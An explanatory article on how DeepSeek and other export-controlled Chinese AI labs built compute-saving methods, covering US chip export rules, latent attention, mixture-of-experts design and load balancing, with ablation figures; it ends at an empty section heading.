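# Efficiency innovation under compute scarcity at DeepSeek and other export-controlled AI labs

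## Export controls, compute and the meaning of efficiency

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that builds large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and DeepSeek and several other Chinese labs have since published methods that train and run such models with less computation. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its app overtook ChatGPT on Apple's US download chart, and Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, lost more than $600 billion of market value in a day. An early study from the Washington think tank CSIS, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, accepted that the technical advances were real but rejected many commentators' conclusion that good models no longer need huge numbers of advanced chips.

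Compute is the computing work a lab has available or uses. Engineers count it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part), in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour) or in dollars. In this dispute, efficiency means algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. A lab can therefore be very efficient and still use a great deal of compute.

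DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, an algorithmic-trading hedge fund that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded in 2015. By mid-2022, before the US export controls, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. CSIS says only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, could match that. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot. The start-up Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) makes the GLM series, and MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, makes models under its own name. Huawei designs the Ascend chips that Chinese labs can buy in place of Nvidia's. Most of these companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

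### How a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters, often words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of transformer layers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Each layer has an attention step, in which a token draws information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

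For the attention step the layer multiplies each token's numbers by learned matrices to get three new lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query *q* of the current token *i* with the key *k* of every token *j* up to that point, and averages the values *v* according to how well they match:

output(i) = Σ_j w(i,j) · v(j), where w(i,j) = softmax over j of [ q(i) · k(j) / √d ]

Here *d* is the length of a key, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. The model compares each token with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and doubling the length roughly quadruples it.

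The keys and values of earlier tokens never change while the model writes, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. In a model of 60 layers whose keys and values each hold 8,192 numbers per layer, every token adds 2 × 60 × 8,192, or about 983,000, numbers to the cache. At two bytes a number, a conversation of 10,000 tokens fills almost 20 gigabytes, a quarter of the memory of an H100, the chip that many American labs used for training in 2023 and 2024. For each new token, the chip must also read the cache and the model's weights (its learned parameters) from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast a chatbot answers.

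In pre-training, a model predicts each next token across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model writes answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the model has to generate all these answers, much of the computation in reinforcement learning resembles serving users and relies on the same parts of the chip.

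### Training, experiments and serving

The final training run produces the released model. Before it, a lab spends compute on experiments, including small models that test an idea, failed runs, and trial runs at increasing scale. Ablations are the most informative of these because they change one component and keep the rest fixed. After release, serving the model, also called inference, uses compute for as long as people use the model.

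Public discussion has often treated the cost of the final training run as the total cost of development. The paper on DeepSeek-V3, the base model behind R1, reports that this run took 2,788,000 GPU-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. A lab that keeps 10,000 chips busy all year has 87.6 million GPU-hours, so a run of that size would use about 3 per cent of them. Most of the argument about how much compute DeepSeek's methods needed concerns the other 97 per cent, which the figure for the run does not cover.

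### What the controls cut

A chip's computing speed determines how much arithmetic it can do per second. An H100 at its peak does about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP needs at least 280,000 H100-hours, and more in practice, because no lab keeps its chips at peak speed. Memory capacity determines how much of a model and its KV cache fits on one chip, and memory bandwidth determines how fast the chip can read them. Interconnect bandwidth determines how fast neighbouring chips can exchange data. It matters most in training, where a lab splits a large model over many chips that must exchange partial results, and slow links can leave those chips idle.

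| Chip | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second, 16-bit numbers) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect | Position under US rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | No sales to China since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | 900 GB/s | No sales to China since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Slower interconnect to meet the 2022 rule; no sales since October 2023 |
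| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Lower speed to meet the 2023 rule; licence needed since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 320 | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | about 390 GB/s | Chinese chip |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | about 780 GB/s | Chinese chip |

Nvidia's numbers are the peak values from its specifications. Huawei publishes less about its chips, and the Ascend rows are approximate.

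The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. They applied to chips that reached both a limit on total processing performance and a limit on interconnect speed. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The TPP limit was 4,800; the A100 scores about 5,000 and the H100 about 15,800. The interconnect limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could keep a chip outside the rule by getting under either limit, and it lowered the interconnect speed.

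According to CSIS, officials assumed that Chinese buyers would fall back on the V100, a 2017 chip, and that a new design for China would take years. But Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips to switch off defective parts after manufacture. It blew some of these fuses on finished A100s to slow the interconnect and sold the result as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100, took a little more redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not fix the rule until October 2023, when it stopped relying on interconnect speed and judged chips by TPP and TPP per unit of chip area. For a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips that computed as fast as the H100.

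Nvidia's next export-compliant chip, the H20, has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed but reads memory about 20 per cent faster. That makes it poor for pre-training but good for serving users. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei's chips also need. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 required a licence, and extended the requirement to any chip with comparable memory or interconnect bandwidth, so the controls now covered the properties that matter for serving. Nvidia took a charge of several billion dollars on unsold stock. The government relented that summer and granted licences.

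The H200 is a much stronger chip than the H20, matching the H100's computing speed and exceeding its memory. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions: shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, and a 25 per cent tariff applies to eligible chips that pass through the US.

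Few chips followed at first. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Beijing was also restricting imports. In August it let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to Chinese customers. Financial Express, citing Reuters, also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That quarter's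 sales cannot explain the whole stock, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a fraction of the price of an H200.

US policy tightened again on 19 November 2026, when a BIS rule on remote access took effect. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to give companies headquartered in China more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. That equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Two days before the remote access rule took effect, Nvidia's interim chief executive,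 Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping AI chips to China despite US approval, and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

In early December 2026, US rules still allow licensed sales of the H20 and H200 but bar Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin generations. Nvidia has said it is shipping none of the licensed chips. Congress is considering two bills that would add further controls. Chips also reach Chinese firms by other routes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee on 3 December that smugglers had brought some into China (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

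### Three claims about the efficiency gains

Accounts of DeepSeek often combine three separate claims: that scarcity caused the efficiency gains, that researchers' labour rather than compute produced them, and that the gains make up for China's shortage of compute. Any one of these could be true while the others are false. For example, a lab might turn to efficiency because it could not buy chips, and still use millions of GPU-hours testing its ideas. All three claims assume that the methods save compute, and the best evidence on whether they do is the labs' own ablations. Ablations cannot show why researchers looked for a method, or how much labour and compute they used to find it.

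Whether scarcity drove Chinese labs to innovate depends on what they would have done with all the chips they wanted, which nobody can observe. The indirect evidence consists of when the techniques were invented, how closely they fit the chips' weak points, and whether labs with plenty of chips came up with the same ideas. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards compute-saving topics such as compression and faster inference. They present this as an association. ChatGPT appeared within two months of the first controls and redirected AI research everywhere, so it could also help explain the shift. DeepSeek's gains may also reflect a wider trend. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that algorithmic progress was already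 cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold every year, and CSIS judged DeepSeek's gains to be in line with that trend. Its analysts were surprised that a Chinese lab had produced them. Scarcity was also milder in some years than the word suggests, since DeepSeek could use High-Flyer's A100s and, until October 2023, buy H800s legally.

Testing the claim about labour requires knowing how much compute went into experiments. If a small team found its methods with a few small tests, skill was the main reason for its success, but if each published method took hundreds of large runs, the team needed the chips as much as the ideas. Relevant evidence includes accounts of how the labs work, counts of their GPU-hours, and statistical studies that estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. DeepSeek's history does not settle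 the question. CSIS credits the lab's skill partly to High-Flyer's long practice in getting the most out of its data centres, but the fund that trained those engineers was also one of the largest owners of AI chips in China.

Whether efficiency gains make up for a shortage of compute depends on who can use them. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found about 75 per cent of the computing performance in their dataset in the United States and 15 per cent in China, a ratio of five to one. The dataset runs to March 2025, covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity and records where machines are located, although Chinese firms have also rented chips abroad. If the ratio is nonetheless right, consider a new method with a compute-equivalent gain of 3, meaning that a lab would need three times the compute to get the same benefit without it. A lab with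 one unit of compute that uses the method works as if it had three, but if a rival with five units adopts it too, the rival works as if it had fifteen, and the ratio is still five to one. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and CSIS reported within weeks of R1's release that American companies were adapting them.

A published method can still expand what a lab with less compute can do. If a task once took two units of compute and the new method cuts that to one, a lab with one unit can now do it, however far ahead its rival is on harder tasks. Evidence that a Chinese model has matched an American one from several months earlier supports this weaker claim, but it is also compatible with an unchanged gap at the frontier.

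## Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in May 2024 with its V2 model and kept it in V3 and R1. The method shrinks the KV cache, which mainly helps a lab serve more users with the same chips. It does much less to reduce the compute needed for training.

The size of the cache follows from a short formula:

cache in bytes = 2 · L · n · d · s · w

Here *L* is the number of layers, *n* the number of heads with their own keys and values, *d* the length of one key, *s* the number of tokens in the text and *w* the number of bytes per stored number. The factor of 2 is there because both keys and values are stored. Meta's Llama-3-70B has 80 layers and 64 heads, with keys of length 128. If every head kept its own keys and values, storing them for a text of 128,000 tokens would take about 336 GB, more than four H100s can hold, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier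 Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026).

Reading the cache also takes time. With full attention, a chip does only about one operation for each byte of cache it reads, according to *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025). An H800 can do about 290 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so most of its arithmetic capacity is idle during this step. Serving many users at once does not help, because each conversation has its own cache.

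### Sharing keys and values between heads

The earlier methods reduce *n*. In *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019), Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which each head has its own query but all heads share one key and one value per token. With 64 heads, this makes the cache 64 times smaller. However, the heads then differ only in their queries, whereas in full attention each head can also represent an earlier token differently.

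Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which small groups of heads share a key and a value. Llama-3-70B has eight groups, which reduce its cache for 128,000 tokens to 42 GB. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) at Google measured the trade-off by testing T5-XXL on summarising, translation and question answering. They averaged the trained model's key and value matrices within each group, then continued pre-training for 5 per cent of the original number of steps. Full attention scored 47.2 on average and took 1.51 seconds per sample. Multi-query attention scored 46.6 in 0.24 seconds, and eight groups scored 47.1 in 0.28 seconds.

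Those results suggest that grouping barely reduces quality, but Ainslie and colleagues cautioned that they had not compared their converted model with one trained from scratch. When they trained smaller T5 models from scratch with multi-query attention, the loss spiked often, and the finished models diverged during fine-tuning on long inputs.

For its V2 paper, DeepSeek compared the methods by training three models from scratch, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 1.33 trillion tokens of text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, the model with full attention scored 45.2, the one with grouped-query attention in eight groups scored 41.2, and the one with multi-query attention scored 37.9. If a loss of four points is typical, a lab has good reason to look for another way to shrink the cache.

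### Compressing keys and values into one vector

Latent attention leaves every head its own keys and values and shrinks what the model stores. Let h(j) be the hidden state of an earlier token *j*, the list of numbers that represents the token as it enters the layer. In DeepSeek-V3 it has 7,168 numbers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the computation, which for a single head comes to this:

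c(j) = D · h(j)

k(j) = U · c(j)

v(j) = V · c(j)

The matrix D compresses the hidden state into a latent vector c(j) of 512 numbers, which all heads share. The cache stores only this vector. Each head has its own matrices U and V, which expand c(j) into that head's key and value. The model learns all three matrices in training.

This would be a poor bargain if the chip had to rebuild every earlier key and value each time it wrote a token. Two identities of matrix algebra avoid that:

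q(i) · [U · c(j)] = [Uᵀ · q(i)] · c(j)

Σ_j w(i,j) · V · c(j) = V · Σ_j w(i,j) · c(j)

The first identity lets the chip multiply the new token's query by Uᵀ once and compare the result directly with all the stored latent vectors. The second lets it average the latent vectors and expand only the average. DeepSeek's published serving code works this way, as Liu, Peng and colleagues explain in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026). Both identities are exact, so any loss of quality must come from compressing the keys and values into latent vectors of 512 numbers.

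### Why position needs a separate key

The attention formula does not account for word order, so shuffling the earlier tokens would leave the output unchanged. Most current models add position information with rotary position encoding, which groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The result of comparing a query with a key then depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

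With rotary encoding, the comparison becomes [R(i) · q(i)] · [R(j) · U · c(j)], where R(j) is the rotation for position *j*. Because R(j) sits between the query and U and is different for every earlier token, no single transformed query works for the whole cache. The chip would have to expand all the latent vectors again at every step, which takes a lot of computation. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) identifies this extra computation as the reason for DeepSeek's next move.

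DeepSeek left the latent keys unrotated and gave position a small key of its own. The layer computes r(j) = R(j) · P · h(j), where P is another learned matrix and r(j) has 64 numbers that all heads share. Each head also gets a matching position query p(i), and the score adds the two comparisons:

score(i,j) = [ q(i) · U · c(j) + p(i) · r(j) ] / √(128 + 64)

A token's position never changes, so the chip rotates r(j) once and stores it next to c(j).

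### The saving in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, each with keys and values of 128 numbers. Full attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Latent attention stores 512 + 64 = 576, about 57 times fewer. Over the model's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, this reduces storage from 4 MB to 70 KB per token, or from 512 GB to 9 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens.

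The factor of 57 overstates the advance over ordinary practice, because many labs already used grouped-query attention. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), who are DeepSeek engineers, compare the model's 70 kilobytes per token with 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Llama-3.1 405B. Part of that gap exists because the other two models have more layers. Per layer, both store 4,096 bytes for each token, about 3.6 times DeepSeek-V3's 1,152. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* finds a similar factor, about four, against Meta's Llama 4 Maverick after adjusting for the difference in hidden-state size.

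### DeepSeek's ablations

The V2 paper compared latent attention with full attention on two pairs of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The models in each pair differed only in their attention layers. DeepSeek trained the smaller pair on 1.33 trillion tokens and the larger pair on 420 billion. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and C-Eval and CMMLU are Chinese counterparts of MMLU.

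| | 16B model, full attention | 16B model, latent attention | 250B model, full attention | 250B model, latent attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 2.5 billion | 2.4 billion | 25.0 billion | 21.5 billion |
| Numbers cached per token | 110,600 | 15,600 | 860,200 | 34,600 |
| BBH | 37.9 | 39.0 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| MMLU | 48.7 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 59.0 |
| C-Eval | 51.6 | 50.9 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
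| CMMLU | 52.3 | 53.4 | 60.7 | 62.5 |

Latent attention scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, by between 1.1 and 4.1 points. This is good evidence that the compression did no serious harm at these sizes, but weaker evidence that latent attention makes a better model, because DeepSeek reported one run of each design and two runs of the same design can easily differ by a point. DeepSeek also trained the larger models on only about 5 per cent of the 8.1 trillion tokens it used for V2, and none of the four tests involves long texts, where the cache matters most.

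Latent attention matched full attention in the mixture-of-experts models, while grouped-query attention fell short of it in the dense 7-billion-parameter models, which use all their parameters for every token. This suggests that latent attention is better than grouped-query attention, but the paper does not compare the two directly on the same architecture.

Wang and Kantarcioglu are also surprised that latent attention performs better, since its compressed matrices can carry less information than the ones they replace. They suspect that the separate position key produced the gain, and they note that DeepSeek reported no ablation of it. The ablations in the V3 paper cover other changes, and the paper refers back to V2 for latent attention. The published runs also don't show how many other designs DeepSeek tried before it settled on this one.

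### Tests by other researchers

Liu and colleagues, led from Pennsylvania State University, made the missing comparison. They trained models of 2.9 billion parameters from scratch on 98.3 billion tokens of educational web text, changing the attention mechanism and adjusting the feed-forward layers to keep total size equal. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. The accuracy column averages seven tests of common-sense reasoning.

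| Attention | Perplexity, average of seven datasets | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 13.86 | 57.81 |
| Multi-query | 14.31 | 57.55 |
| Grouped-query | 14.14 | 57.89 |
| Latent | 13.73 | 58.75 |

The ranking on perplexity agrees with DeepSeek's. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival design, so they had no incentive to favor latent attention, although they rescaled its latent vectors in a way that improved its results. The margins are small. Grouped-query attention was no less accurate than full attention, whereas DeepSeek had found a loss of four points on MMLU, so the loss of accuracy from grouping seems to vary a good deal with the model and the test. When Liu and colleagues added a learned gate to the output of each attention layer, grouped-query attention improved more than latent attention did, and the perplexity gap between them shrank from 0.41 to 0.16. The models were also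 small and trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, so this experiment does not establish what happens on long texts either.

The effect on serving is easier to establish because it follows from the arithmetic. With latent attention, all 128 heads use the same stored numbers, so the chip does far more work on each byte it reads. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* puts the increase at more than a hundredfold, enough to bring the attention step close to the point where arithmetic and memory speed limit a modern chip equally. Each head has to compare 576 numbers instead of 128, but the chip had spare capacity for arithmetic. The smaller cache also leaves room for more users at once. DeepSeek-R1 could serve 128 conversations of 8,192 tokens per chip, while Llama 4 Maverick ran out of memory, even though R1 has 1.7 times as many parameters.

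Latent attention loses some of this advantage when a server splits one conversation over several chips, because every head needs the whole latent vector and so every chip must read all of it. For a model with 64 heads, Liu and colleagues calculate that latent attention on one chip reads 576 numbers per token and layer, while grouped-query attention with eight groups reads 2,048. Over eight chips, grouped-query attention reads 256 on each, while latent attention still reads 576. Their variant divides the latent vector into four parts that different chips can hold, and it ran about 2.8 times faster than latent attention on long texts. An operator can avoid the problem by giving each chip its own conversations, but then every chip needs a full copy of the attention weights.

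Other labs have made different choices. Moonshot AI adopted latent attention for Kimi K2, while Alibaba kept grouped-query attention with eight groups in Qwen3-32B.

### Serving memory and training operations

Latent attention helps pre-training much less, because the model processes each passage all at once and needs no KV cache. Comparing tokens takes slightly more arithmetic, since each key grows from 128 numbers to 192. Smaller matrices make up for this, though how much depends on the baseline. One latent attention layer in DeepSeek-V3 has about 187 million parameters. Full attention with the same 128 heads would have 470 million, but a conventional layer, in which the keys of all heads together are as long as the hidden state, would have 206 million. In the V2 ablation, latent attention cut the larger model's active parameters by 14 per cent, a useful saving in training but far smaller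 than the 25-fold cut in its cache.

The method is also only loosely connected to the export controls, because it does not relieve the H800's slow interconnect. Zhao and colleagues justify it by a problem that every lab shares. They estimate that models' demand for memory grows by more than 1,000 per cent a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50 per cent. Google's researchers had been working on the same bottleneck since 2019. A lab with few chips does gain more from serving extra users on each one, but the same is true of any small company.

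Latent attention shrinks the cache by a constant factor, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) points this out for both latent attention and the grouped designs. At 70 kilobytes a token, the cache for a million-token text still takes 70 GB, most of an H100's memory. The number of comparisons between tokens also still grows with the square of the length, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 as an unsolved problem. DeepSeek has since moved to an attention mechanism that also compresses the cache along the length of the text. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it needs a tenth of the cache of DeepSeek-V3.2 at a million tokens.

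## Fine-grained mixture of experts

Latent attention mostly helps with serving. DeepSeek's larger saving in training comes from the feed-forward half of each layer, where most of a large language model's parameters are. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many separate ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

### How a layer routes tokens

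Let x be a token's hidden state when it reaches the feed-forward step. Each of the layer's N experts has a learned vector e(i) of the same length. A small component, the router, compares x with every e(i) and turns the results into scores that add up to one:

s(i) = softmax over i of [ x · e(i) ]

It keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

g(i) = s(i) if s(i) is among the K highest, otherwise 0

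output = x + Σ_i g(i) · F_i(x)

Here F_i is the network of expert i. When g(i) is zero, the chip skips F_i, so that expert's parameters require no arithmetic for this token. The same is true in the backward pass, which computes the adjustments to the model during training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, two to compute the output and four to compute the adjustments.

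According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 58 of the model's 61 layers have 257 experts each, and a token uses nine in each of those layers. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, and together they hold 656 billion of the model's 671 billion. A token uses 23 billion of the expert parameters, and attention and other parts bring the active total to 37 billion. By the rule of thumb, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as much, but it would probably also be a better model, so that ratio exaggerates the saving at equal quality.

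Inactive parameters still take up memory. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's weights would fill more than eight H800s. Chips that hold different experts must also send tokens to one another, so the method is not well suited to the H800's slow interconnect.

The idea is also much older than the export controls. Researchers proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, and Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google used them in a language model in 2017. Google then applied the method to transformers in GShard (2020), which sent each token to two experts, Switch Transformer (2021), which sent each token to one, and GLaM (2022). Google designs its own AI chips and faced no export controls, so that kind of scarcity cannot explain the basic method. DeepSeek's contribution was to change the size and roles of the experts.

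### Smaller experts and shared experts

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng et al., 2024) argued that earlier designs wasted parameters in two ways. With only 8 or 16 experts in a layer, each expert has to store unrelated knowledge to handle tokens on different subjects. Several experts also end up learning the same things, because tokens of every kind need some common knowledge.

To address the first problem, DeepSeek split each expert into *m* smaller ones, by dividing the inner width of its network by *m*, and activated *m* times as many. Suppose a layer has 16 experts and uses 2 for each token. The router can pick 120 different pairs. If every expert is split into four, the layer has 64 experts and uses 8, and the number of possible combinations rises to 4,426,165,368. The number of parameters in the experts stays the same, because 64 quarter-size experts equal 16 full ones. Their arithmetic per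 token also stays the same, because 8 quarter-size experts equal 2 full ones, though the router needs slightly more computation.

Against the second problem they set some experts aside as shared experts, which process every token and bypass the router. Rajbhandari and colleagues had used such experts in 2022 for engineering reasons, as the DeepSeek team acknowledged. The full layer computes:

output = x + Σ_shared F_i(x) + Σ_routed g(i) · F_i(x)

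If one of the eight places is reserved for a shared expert, the router picks 7 of the remaining 63 experts, which leaves about 553 million combinations. More combinations give the router more choice, but only training can show whether that helps.

### The experiments, from 2 billion to 145 billion parameters

Dai and colleagues trained the first models, which had about 2 billion parameters with 0.3 billion active, on 100 billion tokens each. They measured loss, where lower is better, on the Pile, a large collection of text. A GShard-style model with 2 of 16 experts active reached 1.867, and DeepSeek's design, with the same total and active parameters, reached 1.808. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, DeepSeek's design scored 16.6 against the GShard-style model's 10.2. GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large, and 35 per cent more computation overall, to match the DeepSeek design's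 loss.

A dense model with the same number of parameters reached a loss of 1.806, practically the same as the mixture-of-experts model's, but used 5.7 times the computation. That factor probably overstates the method's advantage, because the dense model's feed-forward step was 16 times the standard size, and a builder with that much compute would normally use more of it for attention.

The ablations at this size tested the two changes separately. Turning one of GShard's experts into a shared expert improved most scores, and splitting the experts into 32 and then 64 improved overall performance each time. The number of shared experts hardly mattered, with losses of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811 for one, two and four. In another test, the researchers switched off the shared expert in the finished model and let the router pick one more, and the loss rose to 2.414. This is weaker evidence than the comparison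 between models trained separately with and without a shared expert, because a model trained with an expert always on will depend on it.

DeepSeek then built two larger models. It compared the 16-billion-parameter model with its own dense 7-billion-parameter model, training both on the same 2 trillion tokens of text. The 145-billion-parameter model was a preliminary trial, trained on 245 billion tokens and compared with a GShard model of similar size and a dense 67-billion-parameter model.

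| Model | Training tokens | Active parameters | Operations per 4,000 tokens (trillion) | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | MMLU | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 7B | 2 trillion | 6.9 billion | 183.5 | 75.4 | 59.7 | 48.2 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 2 trillion | 2.8 billion | 74.4 | 77.1 | 64.8 | 45.0 | 40.6 |
| Dense 67B | 245 billion | 67.4 billion | 2,057.5 | 74.8 | 57.2 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
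| GShard 137B | 245 billion | 21.6 billion | 572.7 | 72.0 | 52.5 | 26.3 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeekMoE 145B | 245 billion | 22.2 billion | 585.6 | 75.8 | 61.1 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| DeepSeekMoE 142B, half the experts active | 245 billion | 12.2 billion | 374.6 | 74.9 | 59.8 | 37.5 | 32.8 |

The 16B model used about 40 per cent of its dense counterpart's computation, and the 145B model 28.5 per cent. Both did better than their dense counterparts on factual recall but three to six points worse on the multiple-choice exams. Dai and colleagues attribute the lower exam scores to reduced attention capacity. Their 16B model had only 0.5 billion attention parameters, against 2.5 billion in the dense 7B, and a multi-query version of the 7B model had also scored poorly on this kind of test. Because the attention layers changed along with the experts, the 16B comparison does not isolate the effect of the experts.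 Their description of the result as "comparable performance" is fair as an average over some twenty tests, but a lab that cared most about exam questions would have been worse off.

GShard 137B is the closer comparison for the expert design, and DeepSeekMoE 145B scored 13 points higher on MMLU with 2 per cent more computation. But all four large models were at an early stage of training, and their ranking could have changed with more tokens. The weakness on exams did not carry over to DeepSeek-V3, whose base model scored 87.1 on MMLU against 84.4 for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, which has 11 times the active parameters. The two models were trained on different data, so the gap cannot be attributed to architecture alone.

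### Keeping the experts equally busy

Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few favourites. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes the damage: neglected experts get too little training signal, and the busy ones become bottlenecks, because chips holding idle experts have to wait for them. The usual remedy adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

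balance loss = α · Σ_i f(i) · P(i)

Here f(i) is the number of tokens expert i received divided by its equal share, P(i) is its average score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. An expert that received twice its share has f(i) = 2, so training pushes its scores down twice as hard as those of an expert with exactly its share.

However, this pressure has nothing to do with predicting the next token. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compares four values of α between 0 and 0.01. Low values left the load badly uneven, while high values kept it even but made the model noticeably worse.

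Their alternative gives each expert a bias b(i), which starts at zero. The router picks the K experts with the highest s(i) + b(i), but weights their outputs by the original s(i). After each batch, the software adjusts the biases:

b(i) ← b(i) + 0.001 if expert i received fewer tokens than average

b(i) ← b(i) − 0.001 if it received more

Training never has to change the scores to balance the load. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) treats the rule as a standard method for solving an assignment problem, in which the biases act like prices that rise when too many tokens are sent to the same expert. The software sets the biases from the previous batch so that later tokens can't affect where earlier ones go. An earlier method, Expert Choice, has this problem because each expert picks its own tokens, although this balances the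 load perfectly. Wang and colleagues calculated that in a nine-layer model Expert Choice could leak more than 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next token. When they made the groups of competing tokens small, the training loss fell by an abnormal 10 per cent.

In their own test models, biases improved the balance far more than the quality. The busiest expert in a 1-billion-parameter model handled 72 per cent more tokens than its equal share with the usual penalty, and 4 per cent more with biases. Perplexity fell from 9.56 to 9.50 in that model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in a 3-billion-parameter one.

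DeepSeek repeated the comparison for V3 at larger sizes. At 15.7 billion parameters, the model with biases scored higher on eight of nine benchmarks, mostly by less than a point. At 228.7 billion, it scored higher on seven, tied on one and scored 1.1 points lower on MMLU. The largest gain was on HumanEval, from 40.2 to 46.3, but that test has 164 programming problems, so the difference amounts to ten problems in a single run of each design. DeepSeek's explanation is that the old penalty forced an even load within every text, while the biases only even out the load across the whole batch, so a medical article can keep using the same few experts. V3 retains a very weak penalty within each text, with α at 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance.

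### What DeepSeek-V4 kept and changed

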